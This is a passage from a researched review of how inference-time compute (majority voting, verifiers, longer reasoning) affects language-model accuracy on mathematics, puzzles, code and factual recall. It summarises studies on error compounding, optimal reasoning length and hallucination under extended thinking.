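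The gap between voting accuracy and coverage, the share of questions that at least one attempt answers correctly, is smaller in recent reasoning models but has not closed. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open models 16 attempts at each of 150 competition-mathematics questions. Voting scored 78.4% and coverage was 87.7%, so even a perfect selector would have gained only 9.3 points. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 attempts was right. The gap is similar on factual questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 attempts at trivia questions scored 77.1% by voting, with coverage of 87.9%. MedCoG's oracle score over five strategies is also a coverage figure.

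### Checkers that make mistakes

For some tasks, software can test each attempt, and the model can keep trying until one passes. This may raise accuracy past the voting plateau, since only one attempt has to be right, but *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that accuracy still has a ceiling when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers.

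Suppose each attempt has probability p of being right and probability f of being wrong but passing the checker anyway, and that the checker accepts every right answer. The first attempt to pass is then right with probability p / (p + f). If p is 10% and f is 5%, that probability is two-thirds. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that some answer passes, but doesn't change the probability that the first one to pass is right.

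Stroebl and colleagues measured this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. One faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models more often wrote faulty programs that passed the original tests. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not reach the score GPT-4o got with one.

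A faulty program that passes can also do damage. When a correct program earned 1 point and a faulty one lost 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested, even with free compute. At those stakes, further attempts are worthwhile only if at least 80% of the programs they add are correct. Easy tasks get a passing program early, and on the hard tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. In this set-up, further attempts never reduce the number of correctly solved tasks, but they can lower the net score, and the point where it starts to fall depends on the penalty for a faulty program.

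Checkers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. They also found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions listed as correct. Wrong rejections mostly waste attempts, and more attempts can make up for them.

Formal proof is the clearest exception. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so f is zero, the ceiling p / (p + f) is 100%, and any gain in coverage is an equal gain in accuracy. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct proved more of the MiniF2F theorems than GPT-4o did with one attempt per theorem. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that it expresses the intended question.

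### The reasoning floor

When there is no checker, as with most questions, the choice of model matters more than the number of attempts. *Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2025) compared five general models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, with reasoning models such as QwQ-32B-Preview and several distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The tests were MATH-500, 30 AIME problems, the GPQA Diamond science questions and a set of programming problems. For majority voting, the general models made 256 attempts per question and the reasoning models made 100. In other methods, a model scored its own attempts, revised them in sequence, or merged proposals from several models.

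*Think Deep, Think Fast* found that the general models did not catch up even with ten times as much inference compute, a limit it calls the "reasoning floor", according to the abstract of its version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The fairest comparison is between Llama-3.3-70B and the version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, since the two are the same size and share a starting point. The general model could not match the retrained one with any of the methods, although general models made the best use of very small compute budgets.

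Among the reasoning models, simple voting matched or beat nearly all the elaborate methods, though voting itself added little. The pattern was less consistent for general models. With Llama-3.3-70B, revising answers in sequence beat voting on every task. Wang and colleagues ran the compute-intensive revision methods only once, so those results are noisy.

This floor reflects how answers were selected as much as how well the models reason. None of the methods used a trained verifier or an outside check, and Wang and colleagues accept that a good verifier might narrow the gap. Brown and colleagues' 8B model produced at least one right answer to nearly every MATH problem when given 10,000 attempts at each. Training for reasoning seems to make the right answer common enough to win a vote.

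The study also found that when a reasoning model answered the same question many times, its correct answers tended to be shorter and to contain fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively". These features take little compute to check and can help select an answer. The comparison is within each question, so it isn't confounded by difficulty as the Microsoft study was. But it doesn't show that cutting an answer short would make it correct, and accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning short.

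### Better selection in 2026

Even the strongest models solve more tasks with several attempts than with one. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) note that on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, going from one attempt to five adds 13.0 points of coverage for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Better selection among the attempts could turn some of that gain into accuracy.

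A model can pick the best of its attempts more accurately by comparing them side by side. A model that scores each attempt alone has no fixed scale and tends to overrate plausible mistakes. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which a model rated its own solutions in pairs, with most comparisons between close contenders. This improved accuracy by up to 10% over separate scoring. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a trained verifier that reads all the candidates together.

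Buvanesh and colleagues simplified the idea with SCORPIO, which shuffles the attempts into random groups, has the model score each group in one call, and averages the scores over several shuffles. With groups of four, it beat the best earlier method by 2 to 7 points on mathematics and puzzles and roughly tied with it on code. But with 128 attempts per question, it levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage.

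Their explanation for the plateau starts from pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. If the model ranks the wrong one higher with probability q, this error splits into two parts:

q = q² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is variance, or inconsistency between repeated judgments, and q² is squared bias. Averaging more judgments makes the ranking consistent, which pushes q towards 0 or 1 and the variance towards zero. Pairs with q near 1 are consistently ranked wrong. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error as compute grows. Majority voting has the same problem, except that it settles on the model's usual answer rather than its usual judgment of the answers.

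A different judge can have different biases. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took four attempts from small models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and asked a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to choose when the answers disagreed. Compared with voting, this raised accuracy by 5.6 points on GSM8K, 9.6 on MATH-500 and 12.7 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering-entrance problems. That closed 71% to 93% of the gap between voting and coverage. In a more structured version, the large model still raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points, while small models checking their own work lowered it by 2.2 to 3.3.

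The arithmetic of the vote explains the difference. In the GSM8K development data, an answer with three of the four votes was right 78% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right about 10% of the time. To justify overturning a 3–1 vote, a checker's approval must therefore be about 32 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. It was 1.6 times as likely when the small models checked themselves and 47.5 times as likely with gpt-oss-120b as the checker.

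Agrawal and colleagues did not test how well the large model does answering the questions on its own, which could weaken the practical case. Ma and Zhang ran a comparison of this kind. They let a stronger model overrule a weaker one's 16-attempt vote when enough of the stronger model's eight attempts agreed on another answer. When the weakest of their three models supplied the original vote, the combination did worse than a plain vote among the stronger model's eight attempts, which took less compute.

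Running code corrected more errors than additional reasoning did. Ma and Zhang had a model write eight programs to solve each question and accepted a new answer only if at least six programs agreed on it. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct votes wrong. Eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning by the same model, under the same rule, changed almost nothing.

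## Puzzles of graded difficulty and the build-up of errors

Hard benchmark questions usually differ from easy ones in several ways, such as their subject and how often similar questions appeared in the training data, so when accuracy falls on the hard ones, it is difficult to say why. With a puzzle of adjustable size, the rules stay fixed and only the amount of work changes. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

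The prompt contains all the puzzle's rules, so models almost never fail because they lack facts. Software can also generate new puzzles and check every move to find where a solution first goes wrong.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study of this kind, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Checker Jumping swaps two rows of checkers on a line, and Blocks World rearranges stacks of blocks. River Crossing takes pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The study compared reasoning models with conventional counterparts (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3). Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

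At equal token budgets, the conventional models matched or outperformed the reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Training for reasoning moved the collapse to larger puzzles but did not prevent it.

The models also wrote more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but close to the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write fewer, although most were far below their limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Microsoft study had left open whether models fail on large problems because they stop too early. The models in the Apple study did stop early, but the researchers did not make them continue, so we still can't tell whether more thinking would have helped.

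Most surprisingly, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before even when the prompt included the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and the model only had to carry out the steps.

### Objections to the study

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the answers were too long to write. At about ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But most models had collapsed by nine disks, when the solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short by choice, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That would explain unfinished lists better than it would explain wrong moves, and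 with eight disks the first error typically came at about move 40 of 255.

His objection to River Crossing was correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that n pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take five pairs across but not six, and the original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The revised version leaves these out, but the collapse remains because it mostly began at three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

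Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of listing its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. Either way, the models seem to know how to solve the puzzle but still make mistakes when they carry out the solution in text. The program also costs far less to generate than the full list of moves.

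A gradual build-up of errors can't explain the failures on River Crossing, because they happen too early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the 31-move Hanoi puzzles but went wrong at around the fourth move of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web.

### Harder puzzles and newer models

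Four puzzles are a small sample. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with 105 puzzles per level, five of each kind. The table shows the accuracy and average token use of the best model, GPT-5, and of Kimi K2, which used the most tokens.

| Level | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 tokens | Kimi K2 accuracy | Kimi K2 tokens |
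|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,200 | 77.1% | 10,600 |
| Human easy | 69.5% | 10,200 | 56.2% | 29,700 |
| Human normal | 58.1% | 17,300 | 41.0% | 43,800 |
| Human hard | 5.7% | 19,900 | 1.0% | 61,300 |

GPT-5 solved six of the hardest puzzles, Kimi K2 solved one, and the other two models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2, solved none. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these scores don't show what the best models can do now.

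None of the four models used fewer tokens on the hardest level, in contrast to Apple's results. But GPT-5 used only 15% more tokens there than on the level below, while its accuracy fell by 52 points. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that more computation alone will not solve the hardest puzzles. Their data cannot establish this, because they varied the difficulty but did not control how many tokens the models used.

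They also looked at what the extra tokens were for. They split the reasoning of the open models into single claims, such as "row 3, column 4 is a tent", checked each claim against the puzzle, and drew a graph of which claims followed from which. They then measured how concentrated the reasoning was:

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log S)

V is the number of claims in the reasoning, S is the smallest number needed to state the solution, and H is the entropy of the logical flow through the graph, which measures how widely the flow spreads. Suppose the reasoning contains 1,000 claims and the solution needs 50. Then η is 0 if the flow spreads evenly over all 1,000 claims, so that H equals log V, and 1 if it spreads evenly over only 50. Among solved puzzles, η had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05). Longer reasoning tended to include more checking around the solution (a correlation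 of 0.53). This checking may be wasteful, or it may have caught the errors.

Among more recent models, the way token use changes with difficulty varies widely. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests models on deductions of adjustable depth. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, and their use rose only modestly. Kimi-K2.6's token use peaked at about depth 16 and then fell, while Qwen3.6-27B's peaked at depths of 8 to 10 and then settled at about half its token limit. Qwen3.5's token use kept rising with depth. Using fewer tokens on hard problems is therefore specific to certain models, and training can presumably change it.

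### How small errors add up

Part of the collapse follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a solution takes t steps, each step is right with probability p, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the answer. Two steps are both right with probability p · p, and all t steps with probability

P(success) = p^t

The chain has even odds of success when p^t = 1/2. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(1/2) / ln(p)

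At 99% reliability per step, t is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. When the error rate ε = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −ε, so t is roughly 0.69/ε and halving the error rate doubles t.

The same arithmetic can produce a sharp drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi without any change in the model. At a constant 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy falls much more abruptly when plotted against disks than against moves.

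A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results, though. A typical first error at move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve fewer than half of the 31-move puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The chance of a mistake on each move seems to rise with the size of the puzzle.

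Eliassi-Rad's study of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family gives a better test, because it covers 12 problem sizes with 100 problems each. The four tasks were adding numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The fitted curve for problems of size n was

P(success) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

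Here p₀ is the success rate on the smallest problems, p∞ is the rate on very large ones (from guessing, for example), and ν sets how slowly success decays. If p₀ is 1 and p∞ is 0, the expression reduces to the compounding formula, with a reliability of e^(−1/ν) per item.

For addition, ν rose from 26 in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) to 364 in the largest (70 billion). If the decay comes from compounding errors, the error rate per number fell from about 3.7% to 0.3%. ν grew with model size to the power of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling a model's size multiplied ν by about 1.6.

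Solution length grew as a power of problem size, and in the list task, doubling the list made solutions about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long in models of every size. Larger models need about as many tokens as smaller ones, but each token takes roughly 47 times as many operations in the 70-billion model as in the smallest, so answering the same problem takes about 47 times as much computation. The 70-billion model can handle additions about 14 times as long, a gain that is less than proportional to the extra computation but far better than logarithmic. These are older models from a single family. The study also counted an answer as wrong if the model hadn't finished reasoning within 75,000 tokens, so some of the decay may reflect that cap.

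*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the exponential formula to a collection of mathematical programming problems, measuring each problem's length by the time people need to solve it. It treats the formula as a baseline because many of these problems depend on finding one correct simplification, after which the rest is short, rather than on completing a long chain of equally risky steps.

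### Small gains per step, much longer tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that because errors compound, small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps half the time, a model needs an accuracy per step of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. On a test of single steps, the gain from each doubling in length shrinks from 21 points to 4. If the value of a model lies in the length of the tasks it can finish, a benchmark of short questions will make progress look slower than it is.

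The argument assumes that the error rate keeps falling by about half each time. It also depends on how much reliability the user needs. A model that is 99.9% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, but if the user needs a 99% chance of success, the task can be only about 10 steps long.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution on its own by supplying both the knowledge and the plan in the prompt. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Without thinking, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model's accuracy (Qwen3-32B) fell below 50% within 15 turns.

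Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, whereas it would have stayed constant if errors had only compounded. The researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it also occurred in larger models. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models performed equally well at turn 100 however many of the earlier answers were wrong, perhaps because they worked out each new turn without referring to those answers.

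The team then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed only a few words. With it, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the compounding formula, Gemini's result implies 99.8% reliability per step and GPT-5's 99.99%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length.

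This is good evidence that thinking before answering can help far more on long tasks than on short ones. The models compared did not have matched token budgets, so the comparison does not show how much each doubling of compute helps. Majority voting over whole answers improved results only marginally.

Sinha and colleagues read Apple's results in the same way. They argue that a model that makes dozens of correct Hanoi moves must have a workable plan, so when it later fails, it has failed to carry out the plan. This explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi results well but fits the River Crossing results badly.

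### A million moves without an error

Voting works much better when it applies to each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made separate calls to a model, discarding answers that showed signs of error, until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

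A worked example shows why this is so effective. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and there is only one competing wrong answer. The right answer is then first to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99% and k at 4, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 96 million, and the million-move solution succeeds about 99% of the time. Each move takes about four votes on average, so about four times the compute raises the length at which a solution has even odds of success from 69 steps to about 67 million.

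In this example, returns per unit of compute are very large. They depend on splitting the task into steps small enough for separate answers to agree, and on errors being mostly random. If the model usually gets a kind of move wrong, voting makes that mistake more certain, as it does with whole answers. But the 20-disk solution shows that the collapse Apple reported at eight or nine disks was a limit on single long answers, and that other ways of spending compute can go far beyond it.

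### An optimal length of reasoning

If each step carries some risk, a model could also lose accuracy by using too many of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, built a theory on this trade-off. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each one easier, but also creates more places to go wrong. Leaving out a constant factor, their formula for the accuracy of an N-step solution is

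A(N) = [(1 − σ) · (1 − e)]^N

Here σ is the chance of setting up a step wrongly, and e is the chance of answering it wrongly, which falls as N rises because each step has less to do. For example, if σ is 1% and e is 1/N², accuracy is 55% with 2 steps, 74% with 4, 81% with 8, 80% with 16 and 70% with 32. Accuracy follows an inverted U because the gain from easier steps outweighs the added risk at first, but once e is close to zero, each further step only adds another 1% chance of failure. In the theory, the best number of steps is higher for harder tasks and lower for more capable models.

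The cleanest evidence comes from small GPT-2 models that Wu and colleagues trained on addition, controlling how much work went into each step. For sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The problems were equally hard regardless of the number of steps, so difficulty can't explain the decline. Accuracy also falls faster than the theory predicts. Smaller steps should be more reliable, but the accuracy per step works out at 98.4% with 24 steps and 99.2% with 5. An error rate that rises along the chain, as in Sinha's experiment, could account for this.

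The evidence from larger models is weaker. Wu and colleagues collected 60 solutions of varied length to each question in a set of hard mathematics problems. The best length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. The larger model's longest solutions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than those of the best length. Picking the best length after seeing the results exaggerates such gaps. If a model were right half the time at every length and produced six solutions at each of ten lengths, the best-scoring length would still average about 80% accuracy.

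Later comparisons mostly point the same way. *Think Deep, Think Fast* had already found that correct answers to a given question tend to be shorter. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest of several attempts beat a random one on mathematics benchmarks by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model. Across all the paper's benchmarks, the longest attempt did 5.4 to 18.8 points worse than a random one. But an attempt may be long because the model was trying to recover from an early mistake.

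Comparisons across questions are even less informative, because difficulty confounds them, as it did in the Microsoft study. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) predicted whether DeepSeek-R1's answers were correct from the results of other attempts (usually one) at the same problem. This method ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 87% of the time without using the reasoning.

Changing the length by instruction avoids both problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) did this on questions where large models did worse than small ones. Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' by 3.1 points. Asking for the answer alone reduced accuracy in both groups, so some reasoning was useful. The large models' results match the inverted U, but only on questions chosen because those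 models did badly. The large models also hadn't been using more steps than the small ones (9.1 on average, against 10.5), so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats the inverted U as a consistent finding, but the curves for the strongest models fit it less obviously. The theory says more capable models should peak earlier, yet on FrontierMath recent models mostly kept improving up to 10 million tokens. Those models may still be on the rising side of the curve because harder problems have later peaks. But unless the location of the peak is predicted in advance, no rising curve can count against the theory. Averaging over many questions also makes a peak harder to see. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), which derives an optimal depth of reasoning from a different model,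 notes that AIME problems vary too much in difficulty to share a single best length.

A more basic weakness is that Wu's formula includes no way for a later step to correct an earlier one. The theory treats checking and backtracking as another way of dividing up the problem, so each extra step can only add risk. If a model catches most of its own mistakes, its accuracy might keep rising well past the predicted peak. The formula also omits the opposite case, in which a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it.

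## Questions of fact answered from memory alone

Answering a question such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" takes almost no reasoning, and the name has to come from the model's weights. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether more inference-time compute helps with such questions, using 14 reasoning models with no access to search or other tools.

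### How the study worked

The questions came from three benchmarks. SimpleQA tests short, often obscure facts, like the award-winner above, and the researchers drew 800 of its questions at random. They drew another 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers topics that many users ask about. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the benchmark's makers selected questions that were hard for open-source models and checked that Wikipedia contains the answers, so most of these facts were probably in the models' training text. The third benchmark, FRAMES (824 questions), requires a model to combine several facts. To name the Pink Floyd album from the year Picasso died, for example, a model has to recall that he died in 1973 and that *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out that year.

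The researchers lengthened thinking in one of three ways, depending on the model. Six models, including GPT-5 and o4-mini, have an effort setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens. For five open models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, the researchers used budget forcing, which means they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times. Budget forcing is the least natural of the three methods because it pushes a model past the point where it would have stopped.

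The researchers instructed most models to answer only if they were sure, and otherwise to say "I don't know". They dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it led those models to decline more than 80% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini compared each response with the reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Human graders disagreed with its label in only 2 of 300 cases. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the hallucination ratio is the share answered incorrectly.

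### Accuracy after the first few hundred tokens

For most models, more reasoning barely changed accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest, with almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points from nearly tripling its thinking. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort, although their token use more than doubled again.

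The two Gemini models did better. On SimpleQA, both gained over 6 points as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing more at 2,048. The smallest budgets often cut their reasoning off midway. For example, one FRAMES question was who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as far as her new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it got as far as the year she would have turned ten, 1968, and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

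Some thinking is better than none. With thinking at its minimum, GPT-5 answered 20.1% of SimpleQA questions and 14.6% of FRAMES questions correctly. At low effort, it used about 480 tokens on SimpleQA and 680 on FRAMES, and its accuracy rose to 41.4% and 64.9%. Part of the gain came from answering more questions, because GPT-5 had declined 75% of the FRAMES questions at the minimum setting. For the two Qwen3 models, thinking roughly doubled accuracy on FRAMES but did not help on SimpleQA, where they scored about 4% without it and slightly less with it.

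Accuracy described as "almost unchanged" may still have risen slightly. Zhao, Hooi and Ng count accuracy as consistently improving only if it rises by more than 2 percentage points at each successive level of thinking. A score near 40% on 800 questions also has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so accuracy that rose by one point per doubling of tokens would look flat in this study. The results do rule out a gain close to the nine points per doubling that o1 showed on AIME.

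The choice of questions and prompt doesn't seem to explain the flat curves. Most of the models tested still showed no steady improvement on *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of 1,000 questions that corrects for SimpleQA's narrow range of sources. The same happened on SimpleQA when the prompt no longer told models to decline if unsure. Removing that instruction did raise wrong answers, to over 90% of all questions for Qwen3-8B and over 70% for o3-mini.

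### More thinking, fewer refusals

Wrong answers often became more common with extra thinking. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio rose by more than 15 points as its average reasoning grew from 300 tokens to 3,300. The ratio rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

Most of these new errors replaced refusals rather than correct answers. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high effort but not at low effort, it had declined to answer 95% at low effort. On the other two benchmarks, the figure was over 85%. Grok-3 mini and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model instead gave fewer wrong answers after longer thinking, but on SimpleQA about 90% of the errors they avoided became refusals, not correct answers.

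A model's tendency to answer is therefore partly separate from its knowledge. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) isolated this tendency by asking models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Because the concepts are invented, every substantive answer is a hallucination. Llama 3.1 8B gave such an answer 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%. Models that declined more questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

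Parallel sampling affected errors differently from longer thinking. Zhao, Hooi and Ng gave five models up to 15 attempts per question and took the most common response. Accuracy stayed level for most of them, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which improved most consistently, gained only 4 points on SimpleQA. But wrong answers fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, again mostly because more questions ended in a refusal. A likely reason is that wrong guesses differ between attempts, while every "I don't know" counts as the same response and so can win the vote. For a user who wants fewer false answers, parallel sampling looks like a better use of compute than longer thinking.

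Thinking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with thinking on and off. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 11.74% of the questions correctly only with thinking on and 7.50% correctly only with thinking off, so thinking mode had a net gain of about 4 points. Some of these changes may not be due to thinking, because a model that samples its answers at random will also change some of them between two runs in the same mode.

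### Signs of confirmation bias

The reasoning text suggests one way a model goes from "I don't know" to a wrong answer. One SimpleQA question asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b listed 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain and declined to answer. At high effort, it listed several years, including 2008 and 2004, and then wrote "maybe in 2005". It then cited supporting evidence, including a line from his CV and an entry in the association's list of fellows, although it could consult neither. It finally answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

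Zhao, Hooi and Ng compare this pattern to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar with a question about a bail bond from 2006. With 256 tokens, it ran out of tokens and declined to answer. With 512, it wrote that CNN and *The New York Times* agreed on $2 million and gave that as its answer, although the bond was $3,000.

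They also measured where the eventual answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning when it answered SimpleQA questions wrongly. It appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort, but only 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answer actually came about three times as many tokens from the start. The wrong answer also recurred more often at high effort, but longer reasoning leaves more room for repetition.

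*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) provides some supporting evidence from models that answer questions about images. Those models became more confident as their reasoning converged on an answer, but length by itself was associated with lower confidence. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to correct itself, and *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) argues that a proper test must count corrections as well as new errors. One such test would insert a wrong date early in the reasoning and measure how often the model adopts it, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong totals in a model's earlier answers.

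### Results from 2026 models

No one seems to have repeated the whole study on newer models, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, has done something close. It ran some models at several effort settings on *AA-Omniscience*, its benchmark of 6,000 questions from fields including law, health and software engineering. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, so the table converts the March 2026 results into shares of all questions.

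| Model | Effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | low | 37.4% | 47.5% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5 | high | 40.7% | 48.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | extra high | 43.8% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | low | 15.7% | 65.9% | 18.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | high | 21.5% | 71.6% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low | 47.1% | 44.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | high | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% |

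All four models declined fewer questions at higher effort, as most did in the 14-model study, but they also gave more right answers. GPT-5 scored 38.9% at medium effort, 1.4 points more than at the lower setting, and gained another 1.8 points at the higher one. A test of 800 questions could easily miss such a small, steady rise. If GPT-5's token use grew about tenfold, as it did on SimpleQA, it gained about one point each time its token use doubled.

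Whether the extra attempts were worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Artificial Analysis scores models by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. GPT-5.2's score fell by one point between medium and extra-high effort, because its share of right answers rose by 6.1 points and its share of wrong ones by 7.1. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by almost 14 points, because it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This result is the clearest exception to the claim that longer thinking does not help with facts.

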